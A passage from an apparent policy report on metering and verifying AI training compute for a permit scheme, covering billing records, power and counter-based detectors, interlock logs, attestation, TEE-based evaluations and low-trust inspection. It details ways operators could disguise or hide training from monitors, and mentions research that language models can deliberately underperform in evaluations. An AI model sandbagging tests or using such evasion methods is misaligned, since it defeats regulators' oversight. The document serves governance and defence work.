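The bill shows the chip-hours and the manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed, but the bill doesn't show utilisation. The same 139 million chip-hours at full utilisation would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator charged for this upper bound, a developer who ran its chips at 40% utilisation would pay for two and a half times the compute it used. If the regulator assumed 40% for everybody, the charge would in effect be on chip-hours, and a developer who ran its chips at 50% would get a quarter more compute for the same money.

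Even developers don't always know their utilisation. *It's All Training* assumes 20% when converting about 6,145 chip-hours into 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, because utilisation had not been tracked for every job. At 40% the total would double. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those figures give nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶. A rough estimate is good enough for deciding whom to investigate, but less satisfactory when each 10²⁵ FLOP costs $2 million.

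*Governing Through the Cloud* rates billing records as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, which is a strong advantage. The compute provider could still alter them, which matters most when the provider is also the developer. The records reveal little about private work beyond how many chips the customer had and when.

Billing records also provide some initial evidence of the type of work being done. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is more likely to be training a large model than one who rents the same number scattered across several sites. However, the bill would be the same whether the customer used the networked chips for a single huge training run, many small ones or inference.

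### Power and network measurements

Network traffic helps separate these cases. Chips working on the same training run constantly exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet. Compute providers often record this traffic to keep their clusters running well, so a regulator might need no new equipment. A customer could change the pattern, though *Governing Through the Cloud* says this would probably slow the work down. Traffic measurements can show which chips worked together without revealing the data's contents, but they give only indirect evidence of how many FLOP the chips performed.

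Power seems a more natural measure of quantity, because every operation uses energy. The trouble is that different operations use very different amounts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, and found costs from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this variation came from the number format. They then calculated how much hidden work an operator could do without making a perfect power meter's reading look suspicious. They express it as a ratio:

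β = largest possible hidden compute ÷ the chips' full capacity in the declared number format

Hidden work has to fit within two limits. It can use only as much energy as the declared work might plausibly have used itself, and only the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share h of capacity, then:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and (1 − h) × γ

Here s reflects uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, b reflects uncertainty about idle power, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. For the A100, s is about 2.1, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. The power reading would then be consistent with more hidden work than the chips could do in the declared format even if they did nothing else.

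This worst case combines conditions that might never occur together, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the H100s in the example behaved similarly, that would be 0.41 × 5 × 10²⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a second run as large as the declared one. This may overstate what a cheat could do, because a chip at 40% utilisation spends much of its remaining time waiting for data and may not be able to do other work. With the most extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under observation, β fell to 0.059. In the example, that still leaves about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold.

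Power draw is better evidence of the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because it depends on when requests arrive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The method needs only two power readings a second. The best disguise they found did not slow the computation, but in small training experiments it required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. Their power readings were simulated, though, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

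A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

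An operator can't use software to falsify an outside sensor's readings if the regulator owns and protects the sensor. The operator can still disguise the work by changing it to produce a different signal. A facility meter reveals little about private work, but a fast probe may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of models, so developers would have good reason to ask who kept the recordings.

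### Chip counters

Performance counters built into the chip record things like the number of instructions executed and how busy the cores have been. They can supply the utilisation figure missing from the bill. If the counters on the example cluster showed an average of 40%, the estimate would fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes even this figure as an upper bound for any one workload, because some of the operations may have belonged to something else.

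The counters can also help to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, in machines with up to eight chips. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then improved the detector, ending with 20 families of disguise. They tested the detector on each family after leaving that family out of the data used to build it. It averaged 95.2% accuracy, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked.

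| Study | Signal and setting | Ordinary work | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power, simulated | At least 96% of training found | As little as 27% found in five minutes, at least 87% over a day | 1% in five minutes, 0.1% over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy across training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% found, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Not separately stated for the main detector |
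| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, disguised runs included | 43–87% accuracy | 3.06% |

These error rates, though low for a laboratory test, are high for law enforcement. Suppose a compute provider checks 10,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's overall rates, the detector would probably find all ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 306 others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Such an alarm could reasonably justify a regulator asking questions, but not imposing a fine. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests asking customers to declare their intended use first and investigating when the classification is uncertain.

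Counter readings don't include the model or its training data, so they protect privacy fairly well. Their main weakness is that whoever owns the machine controls the software that reads the counters. A customer who rents chips can't normally interfere with the compute provider's readings, but an operator with its own data centre could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that some hardware protection would prevent this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to do without protected hardware by measuring the chip's timing and memory behaviour. It presents this method as an addition to attestation rather than a replacement.

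### Secure meters and the multi-chip log

A secure meter would provide that protection. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a device that combines a small processor with a sealed enclosure. The processor monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. The enclosure shows signs of tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. In their preferred design, which they call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor. A modified network card might be able to do this job.

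Metering each chip separately isn't enough if permits apply only to large training runs. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its data centre for training and 80% for inference, when the whole building is working on one training run. A developer might also describe consecutive parts of one run as unrelated projects. To prevent this, each piece of data would carry a record of the compute that might have contributed to it:

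1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every chip that could have influenced the data and a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
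5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock issues a signed certificate containing the log.

The log has to record each chip's work separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If the log kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's work, and chip A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips routinely exchange.

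The count could also miss training done outside the cluster, because a developer could do half the training elsewhere and bring in the result as if it were ordinary data. To address this, the interlock would record the amount of outside data and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could inspect samples, confirm that people had written the material and vouch for the data with that hash.

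Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had been recorded some months earlier. If a run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and every restart required a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by this route. The system could accept small amounts of unexplained data without delay, but the log would track their total to keep it small. The auditing option seems awkward for developers who train on text written by other models, since an auditor couldn't certify that text as human-written. Such text would need its own FLOP log.

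The log would show how many chips contributed and how much computation they did, but not the model. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping more detailed records at the data centre, as a flight recorder does on an aircraft, and opening them only after an incident. Regulators could also receive the records after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors.

Nobody has built the complete system, and the log would be only as accurate as the count on each chip. Petrie and Aarne allow for counts based on performance counters, the chip's instructions or power use, but the A100 experiments suggest that power use would be a poor choice. The log can also miss work whose results never reach another chip, such as failed attempts to generate training text. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with built-in meters would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the unmetered chips used at the frontier.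 Adding metering devices to existing chips would be quicker, but a determined owner might find these easier to detach than built-in meters.

### Which operations should count?

Even a perfect meter needs rules about what to charge for.

Chips can perform more operations per second when they use shorter numbers. The A100's published peak is 19.5 × 10¹² operations per second for standard 32-bit numbers and 32 times that, 624 × 10¹², for 8-bit integers. Integer operations aren't strictly FLOPs. The American reporting threshold covered both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point ones. A permit that counted only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to switch to integers. Counting every operation equally would remove that incentive, but an operation on short numbers would then count as much as one on long numbers. A regulator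 could weight operations by format, but this would make the meter more complicated.

**Repeated and failed work.** The final model may account for only a small part of a project's compute. The work behind *It's All Training* took 16,044 chip-hours. About 6,145 of these went to producing the final set of training data, and the rest were exploratory. Charging for everything would be simpler, because nobody would have to decide which experiments contributed to the result. It would also mean charging for work lost when a machine breaks down, although a regulator might allow refunds for this.

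**Synthetic data and distillation.** In the same project, generating text took 10,804 chip-hours, more than twice the 4,936 used for training. The project also made about 42,000 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the total excludes the compute Google used to answer them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards training compute.

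Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, raises the same problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in such ways. A permit that covered inference would at least count the compute the first model used to produce the outputs, which a permit for training alone would miss.

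**Fine-tuning earlier models.** Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the model in the example, a third is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use several times the EU's 10²⁵ threshold to modify the model without taking on those duties. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit of 15% for the former American rules because they found a measurable improvement in performance at about that level. A metered permit could remove the need for such a limit by charging for fine-tuning as it happens. To set the risk multiplier, the regulator would still need to know which model the company started from.

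A developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it between compute providers and not declaring all its accounts. If it trained for a few weeks with one company and then moved the unfinished model to another, neither would record a large total. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers record the rate of computing as well as the amount, because each would still have rented the developer enough chips at once to attract attention. The multi-chip log would let a regulator combine the parts without double counting, provided both companies had interlocks.

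### Proving that no other run took place

A developer may also need to prove that it hasn't carried out a large run without permits. It can do this by accounting for everything its chips did, since it can't produce direct evidence that a run didn't happen.

Billing records are enough to show that a small customer stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. If it rented a million H100-hours in total, it can't have performed more than 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision, even at full utilisation. Doubling this to allow for a faster number format gives 7.2 × 10²⁴. Such an upper bound is too loose for calculating a charge, but it can clear many customers without anyone examining their work.

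The task is much harder for a large developer. One with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run the size of the example would use 16% of them, which would be hard to overlook. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 0.8%, so the developer would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours to rule one out.

An inspector would first need a complete list of the chips. The developer would declare the jobs each chip had run, and the inspector would check that these filled all the available hours and added up to the right amount of compute. Finally, the inspector would have to check that the declared jobs were genuine and that nothing else had run alongside them. A chip can switch rapidly between two jobs, so an undeclared job could run during hours the developer had already accounted for.

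*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to do this last check. Kimpson recorded the current that an H200 drew while it was idle or doing permitted inference, and had a detector flag anything that looked different. Because the detector isn't taught to recognise training, the inspector doesn't need to predict how a developer might disguise it. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

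One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, the inspector would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The inspector could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips. Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work across a data centre.

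The test also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the detector usually flags that work constantly, which makes the mistake obvious. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal, and may then miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson found that running known training as a test exposed some of these failures, but not all of them. The inspector would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

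Even a perfect count of compute covers only the chips on the list. If 50,000 of the frontier chips with no known owner were H100s in one cluster, they could complete the example run in about four months.

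## What can attestation prove, from the chip to the test result?

A regulator who receives a meter reading needs to know which machine produced it and whether anyone altered the metering software. The regulator can check both through attestation, which provides a signed report of what a chip is running. Attestation can also link a test result to the model tested, and that model to the one customers later use.

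### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation relies on digital signatures and on hashes, the short fingerprints that the multi-chip log also uses to identify outside data. A hash has a fixed length, often 256 bits, even for a model of several terabytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a regulator can use the hash to recognise a file it isn't allowed to see.

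A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that the message hasn't changed since. To identify the chip that holds the private key, the regulator needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip. The manufacturer might certify a factory's key, and the factory might then certify the key of each chip it makes. The regulator follows this certificate chain back to the manufacturer's main public key, which it already has from a reliable source.

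Attestation then works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip. Nvidia, according to Ansari, fuses keys into its H100 in the factory.
2. When the machine starts, it takes the hash of each program before running it and adds the hash to a protected register.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the challenge, the contents of the register and any extra data the software supplies, such as a meter reading.
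5. The regulator checks the certificate chain, the signature and the challenge. It then compares the register with its reference values, the values that approved software would produce.

The register commonly works by this rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program)

The register's final value depends on every program and on their order. An unapproved program can't restore the approved value afterwards, because it can only add to the register.

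Each step prevents a different kind of fraud. Without the certificate, any computer could pose as an AI chip. Without the measurements, a genuine chip could run a meter that counts only half its operations. Without the challenge, the developer could save a report made while the approved software was running, install other software, and send the old report whenever the regulator asked.

The regulator also needs a reason to approve the software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose publishing the code and its build instructions so that anyone can inspect the code, rebuild it and confirm that the hash matches. If somebody finds a security flaw in an approved version, the regulator can remove its hash from the list. Until then, a meter with an arithmetic error will still pass attestation. Measurements at start-up also don't show whether someone took control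 of the program later.

Keeping the work private requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Cloud companies already offer TEEs for processing private data on rented machines, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues describe this protection as working on only one H100 at a time. Ansari does too, but relies on a 2025 paper for this and reports that Nvidia planned to support several. Because frontier training uses thousands of chips, Ansari considers TEEs better suited to small, bounded tasks than to attesting a whole training run. Running a safety test on a finished model is closer to a small, bounded task.

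### Following one permit from chip to customer

No published design appears to connect every stage from the chip to the customer. The reconstructed chain below combines Petrie and Aarne's multi-chip log with the *Attestable Audits* protocol and some of the mechanisms Ansari describes.

Suppose the developer in the permit example has finished its run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants the 0.8 multiplier. The regulator has to establish that the developer's own chips did the computing, that this computing produced the model, and that the evaluator tested the same model customers will get. Each record therefore has to identify the one before it.

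| Join | What binds the two records | What a cheat could substitute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity to software | Measurements signed with that chip's key | A report from another machine that runs approved software |
| Software to meter reading | The reading and its dates inside the signed report | A reading from a quieter month |
| Meter reading to finished model | The model's hash in the same signed log as the FLOP count | The log of a smaller training run |
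| Finished model to evaluation | A hash of the model, taken by the TEE that runs the test | A more cautious model trained to pass |
| Evaluation to result | One signature over the hashes of the model and the test, and the score | A score from an easier test |
| Result to model served | A hash check when the model is loaded for customers | A cheaper or less restricted model |

**Chip identity.** A certificate shows that a genuine chip answered the challenge, but not where the chip is. The developer could forward the challenge to a chip running approved software in another building and present the answer as coming from the developer's own cluster. A registry of which company owns each chip would reveal the swap if the other chip belonged to someone else. Ansari also describes a location check, in which servers at known places measure how long a chip takes to answer. No signal travels faster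 than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check would detect that a chip was in the wrong country, but not that it was in a neighbouring building.

**From the meter to the model.** Linking metered compute to a particular model is probably the hardest step, because the multi-chip log depends on hardware that nobody has built. Proof-of-learning, another method Ansari covers, relies on records of the training itself. The developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters and records the data used between copies. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that each starting copy leads to the next one. The records of a small run would not lead to the parameters of a large model.

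If the developer saved 1,000 equally spaced copies, repeating ten intervals would take 1% of the original compute, or about $2.8 million of the $278 million the developer paid in rent. That seems affordable for a run of this size, but Ansari reports that current versions lack a proof of security and that no production system can yet handle frontier training without prohibitive extra cost.

**Repeated tests.** A signed score shows that a model achieved it, but not how many times the developer ran the test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary between runs. Schnabl and colleagues tested one compressed model in three set-ups on the same kind of processor, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on a test of general knowledge. They attribute the differences to this randomness. A developer who ran the test ten times and published only the best score might gain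 a few points without changing the model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE publishes an attestation before the test begins. A public log of these attestations could show which tests started but have no reported score.

**Later changes.** In the earlier example, the hospital bought an April version of a model tested in March. The hash check at the last join would have let the hospital's software detect the mismatch immediately. But correcting a harmless mistake also changes the hash, and the hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, so the regulator would still need a rule for deciding which changes require a new test.

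The hash also covers only the files it was computed from. A model runs through a harness, meaning the software, tools and settings around it. If nobody measures the harness, the developer can connect new tools or remove a filter for dangerous requests without changing the model's hash.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, published a working prototype of the later part of this chain in June 2025. They wanted to solve a problem of mutual distrust. A developer doesn't want to give its model to an evaluator, and an evaluator doesn't want to give its test questions to a developer, who could train the model on them. The prototype lets both send their secrets to a TEE:

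1. The TEE starts from public software, creates a new pair of keys and publishes the public key inside an attestation.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer uses the key to encrypt the model, and the evaluator uses it to encrypt the test.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the system.
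4. It publishes a single overall score, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and then shuts down.
5. When the developer wants to serve customers, another TEE fetches these records and loads the model. It stops if the hash doesn't match.
6. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, question, answer and test score.

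The paper leaves some details to real implementations, including protection against the reuse of old messages. Its pseudocode for step 4 lists only the hashes of the model and the test as signed data, and publishes the score separately. A real system would have to sign the score too, or someone could put a better score beside a genuine signature.

The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs run on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the researchers quantised the model, compressing it by storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat includes attempts to provoke harmful answers. They compared the results with those from the same compressed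 model outside a TEE, and from the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre chip.

| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | L40S, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
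| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of using the L40S, but this matches the figure for an ordinary processor without a TEE. The table gives about 48 times with the TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from using a processor poorly suited to AI. The TEE itself slightly more than doubles the cost, mainly because it needs a larger machine.

At these rates, an evaluation of ten million tokens would cost $580 and take about two months in the TEE, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the L40S. The price is trivial when a better grade is worth $24 million to the developer. The delay is more serious, though splitting the questions across several machines could shorten it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE on an AI chip could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't test one.

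Compression also makes the tested model different from the one customers may use. In an optional step, a TEE compresses the model and signs a statement proving that the small version came from the large one, but the statement doesn't prove that the two behave alike. On MMLU the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower, though the researchers also gave the two models different limits on text length. If compression removes a dangerous ability, the evaluator could rate the original as safer than it is.

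The original model may not fit in the TEE. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, while an H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory. A frontier evaluation would therefore need a TEE that covers several chips.

Everyone who relies on the prototype also has to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and owns the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that relying parties can choose which attestation to believe. This would make a false result harder to fake. It would also make a leak more likely, because every TEE has to decrypt the model and the test, so breaking any one TEE would expose both.

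### Signed receipts for individual answers

Evaluations happen occasionally, but a purchaser may need to know what a system did on a particular day. A signed receipt records one answer or decision. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a short format for these receipts. The system's operator records a hash of the request, the model's name, the rules the operator applied, the time and whether it allowed the request, then signs the record. A purchaser with the operator's public key can check the receipt years later without contacting the operator.

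Such a receipt shows that the operator signed these statements and that nobody has changed them since. Chueayen acknowledges that it shows little else. The operator chooses the time on the receipt, and nothing proves that the model named on it actually ran. The operator could also decline to issue a receipt for an embarrassing decision, and a purchaser would need some other record to notice that it was missing. The privacy protection is also limited, because someone who can guess a short request can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

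*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) links the receipt to hardware. Software inside a TEE signs the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and a reference to the TEE's attestation. The purchaser, or someone acting for it, still has to check that attestation. The current version works with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX, another TEE for ordinary processors. It doesn't cover attestation by AI chips or linking receipts in a chain, both of which a permit would need.

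Both formats are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They expire after six months unless someone replaces them. Tsyrulnikov's draft of 5 July 2026, which the IETF's site lists as "Work in Progress", expires on 6 January 2027, and Chueayen's August draft expires on 9 February.

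### What a genuine attestation can still miss

An attested MMLU score of 51.4% is good evidence that a model answered about half the questions correctly. MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge, so the score doesn't show that the model would refuse to help someone attack a power station.

Even a relevant test may make an unsafe model look safe. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous ability this way, its low score would be misleading even though every hash and signature was valid.

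Like a meter, attestation can't show that chips missing from the regulator's list stayed idle. A developer could pass every check on its declared chips while training a model on undeclared ones.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

TEEs were mainly a way to protect a customer's data from the cloud company and its other customers. Under a permit scheme, the owner of the chips may have a reason to cheat and can open the machine. Attackers with physical access have already broken TEEs, so a regulator should treat an attestation from a machine in a suspect's possession as strong evidence rather than proof.

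Ansari examined this problem in a feasibility taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, published in April 2026. Seven monitor compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. He rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, in need of research or speculative. He rates attestation based on existing commercial TEEs as near-term. A version that could resist a government in possession of the chips still needs research, as do proof-of-learning and hardware-enforced licences. A system in which several governments must cryptographically approve each large training run is speculative. Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work, not on new tests or a survey of engineers.

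By these ratings, a domestic regulator could start with billing records and company reports, then add attested tests for models small enough to fit in a TEE. A treaty between rival states would depend mostly on the least developed mechanisms. The difference follows from who might attack the hardware, which Ansari divides into three tiers:

| Adversary | Likely attack | Adequate protection |
|---|---|---|
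| Company avoiding charges or reports | Altered software, disguised workloads | Signed software and checks at start-up |
| Well-funded group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | Enough resistance to make cheating cost more than complying |
| National government | Laboratory attacks, or a hidden flaw added during manufacture | Tampering that inspectors can detect |

Ansari concludes that the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that a successful attack leaves marks an inspector can find. A tamper-proof chip would have to defeat every attack, including those of a national laboratory. He compares the tamper-evident approach with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries do with their nuclear material. Laboratory attacks are also slow, and he thinks even a government would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one at a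 time. A flaw added at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect a whole production run.

The argument about scale is convincing for meters but weaker for evaluations. A developer who wanted to halve the reading for a cluster of 60,000 chips would have to tamper with a large share of them, and inspectors could open a random sample. A false evaluation might require breaking only the one TEE that ran the test, and the forged score would then apply to a model with millions of users. So it would make sense to run the test on a machine the developer can't physically reach, even if the meters stay in the developer's data centre.

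### Verification without mutually trusted chips

Rival governments might reject attestation altogether, because each could suspect the other of hiding something in the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions researchers who altered a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the alteration. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

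Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, so that nobody has to trust the chips' own reports. All outside communication would pass through monitored optical fibres. A splitter on each fibre would copy the light to a network tap, a simple device that hashes the traffic. A splitter can be little more than two glass fibres fused together, and inspectors from both sides could examine it under a microscope.

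The system would work as follows:

1. The tap hashes all the traffic, without interpreting it, and sends the hashes to the verifier, which could be a regulator or another government.
2. The developer receives a copy of the same hashes and recalculates them from its own record of the traffic. This shows that the tap sent out nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, with a list of what each part was for.
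4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer enters the matching traffic into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
5. The developer's computers and the verifier's computers each check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and look for violations.
6. If they agree, both sides receive a short verdict. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the building and an investigation begins.

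A hidden message could still travel in the exact timing or colour of the light that carries the hashes. The developer would therefore convert the signal to electricity and back before it left the building, and the verifier would check that the hashes came through unchanged.

The developer can't rewrite its records later because the verifier already has their hashes. It also doesn't know which ones the verifier will pick, so checking a small sample can be enough:

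chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of false records and n is the number checked. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP used 0.8% of a year's chip-hours. If the same share of its records were false, and every check of a false record exposed it, 300 checks would have about a 91% chance of catching the developer and 1,000 would have more than 99.9%. These chances would be the same for a million records or a billion.

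Cankaya assumes that the cheater wants to stay hidden. This greatly helps the verifier, because a covert attacker fails the first time anyone notices, whereas an open one can keep trying until something works. The same reasoning supports Ansari's case for tamper-evident chips.

The weakest assumption is probably that every check gives a clear answer. AI chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, even when nobody has cheated. A stray cosmic ray can also change a bit. If mismatches are common, a cheater can pass off a violation as an accident, but if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for ordinary errors first and agree in advance on how to investigate any other mismatches.

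The system is also better suited to inference than to training. During inference, the fibres that connect a group of servers to the outside carry questions and answers, which are fairly small and easy to interpret. During training, chips exchange far more data with one another, and tapping those connections would be harder and more expensive. A regulator that charges mainly for large training runs would need evidence from those connections.

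Cankaya's system is still a design. The aim is for its equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to install. The system would also need guards, sensors and regular inspections to ensure that no cable bypassed the taps. A domestic permit scheme could probably do without much of this. But Cankaya doubts that checking totals such as training FLOP would be enough to stop covert AI development. If that is right, even an accurate compute meter would give rival states too little information.

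### Lucid Computing's planned testbed

Researchers have tested some of these components separately, but someone trying to cheat would attack the complete system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test several of them together at a government-funded research institute. The company would fit its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, which would continue to do the institute's normal work. The system would try to verify where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded.

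A separate circuit board would start before the rest of each server, check the server's basic software and sign its power readings. Trusted execution environments would attest to the running software and the model. A programmable network card would restrict the traffic and record its volume and pattern, but not its contents. Another machine would compare this evidence with a signed list of jobs and issue a receipt linked to the previous one. This would cover several connections in the permit chain, but none of the three claims concerns the result of a safety test.

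The institute would provide an independent red team, a group that tries to defeat the system, and Lucid Computing would not see its plans in advance. The two would agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. This independence is valuable because Lucid Computing is developing verification technology itself and has an interest in a good result. It allows 18 months for the project and sets these targets:

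- estimates of compute from power readings are within 10% of H100 benchmarks;
- the system detects when someone moves the chips without permission;
- it detects network traffic above the approved limit;
- the company fixes every serious security flaw that the red team finds.

A 10% error in the permit example would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $4 million in permits before any multiplier. The target may also be easier to meet on standard benchmarks than on workloads chosen by a cheat, because energy per operation on the A100 varied about 25-fold in experiments by Kimpson and colleagues. A better test would let the red team choose the workload.

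The announcement sets out a plan and reports no results. Lucid Computing acknowledges that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale to 100,000. It expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and the need to prove that workers installed each one correctly. At eight chips per server, a 100,000-chip cluster would have 12,500 servers to equip and inspect.

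## Who should evaluate the AI systems, and who should pay them?

Attestation can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was hard enough or that whoever ran it wanted to find problems. In the permit example, the evaluator's grade changes the developer's bill by up to $24 million. A permit scheme therefore has to specify what evaluators examine, how much access they get, and who chooses and pays them.

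### Testing models, checking safeguards and auditing companies

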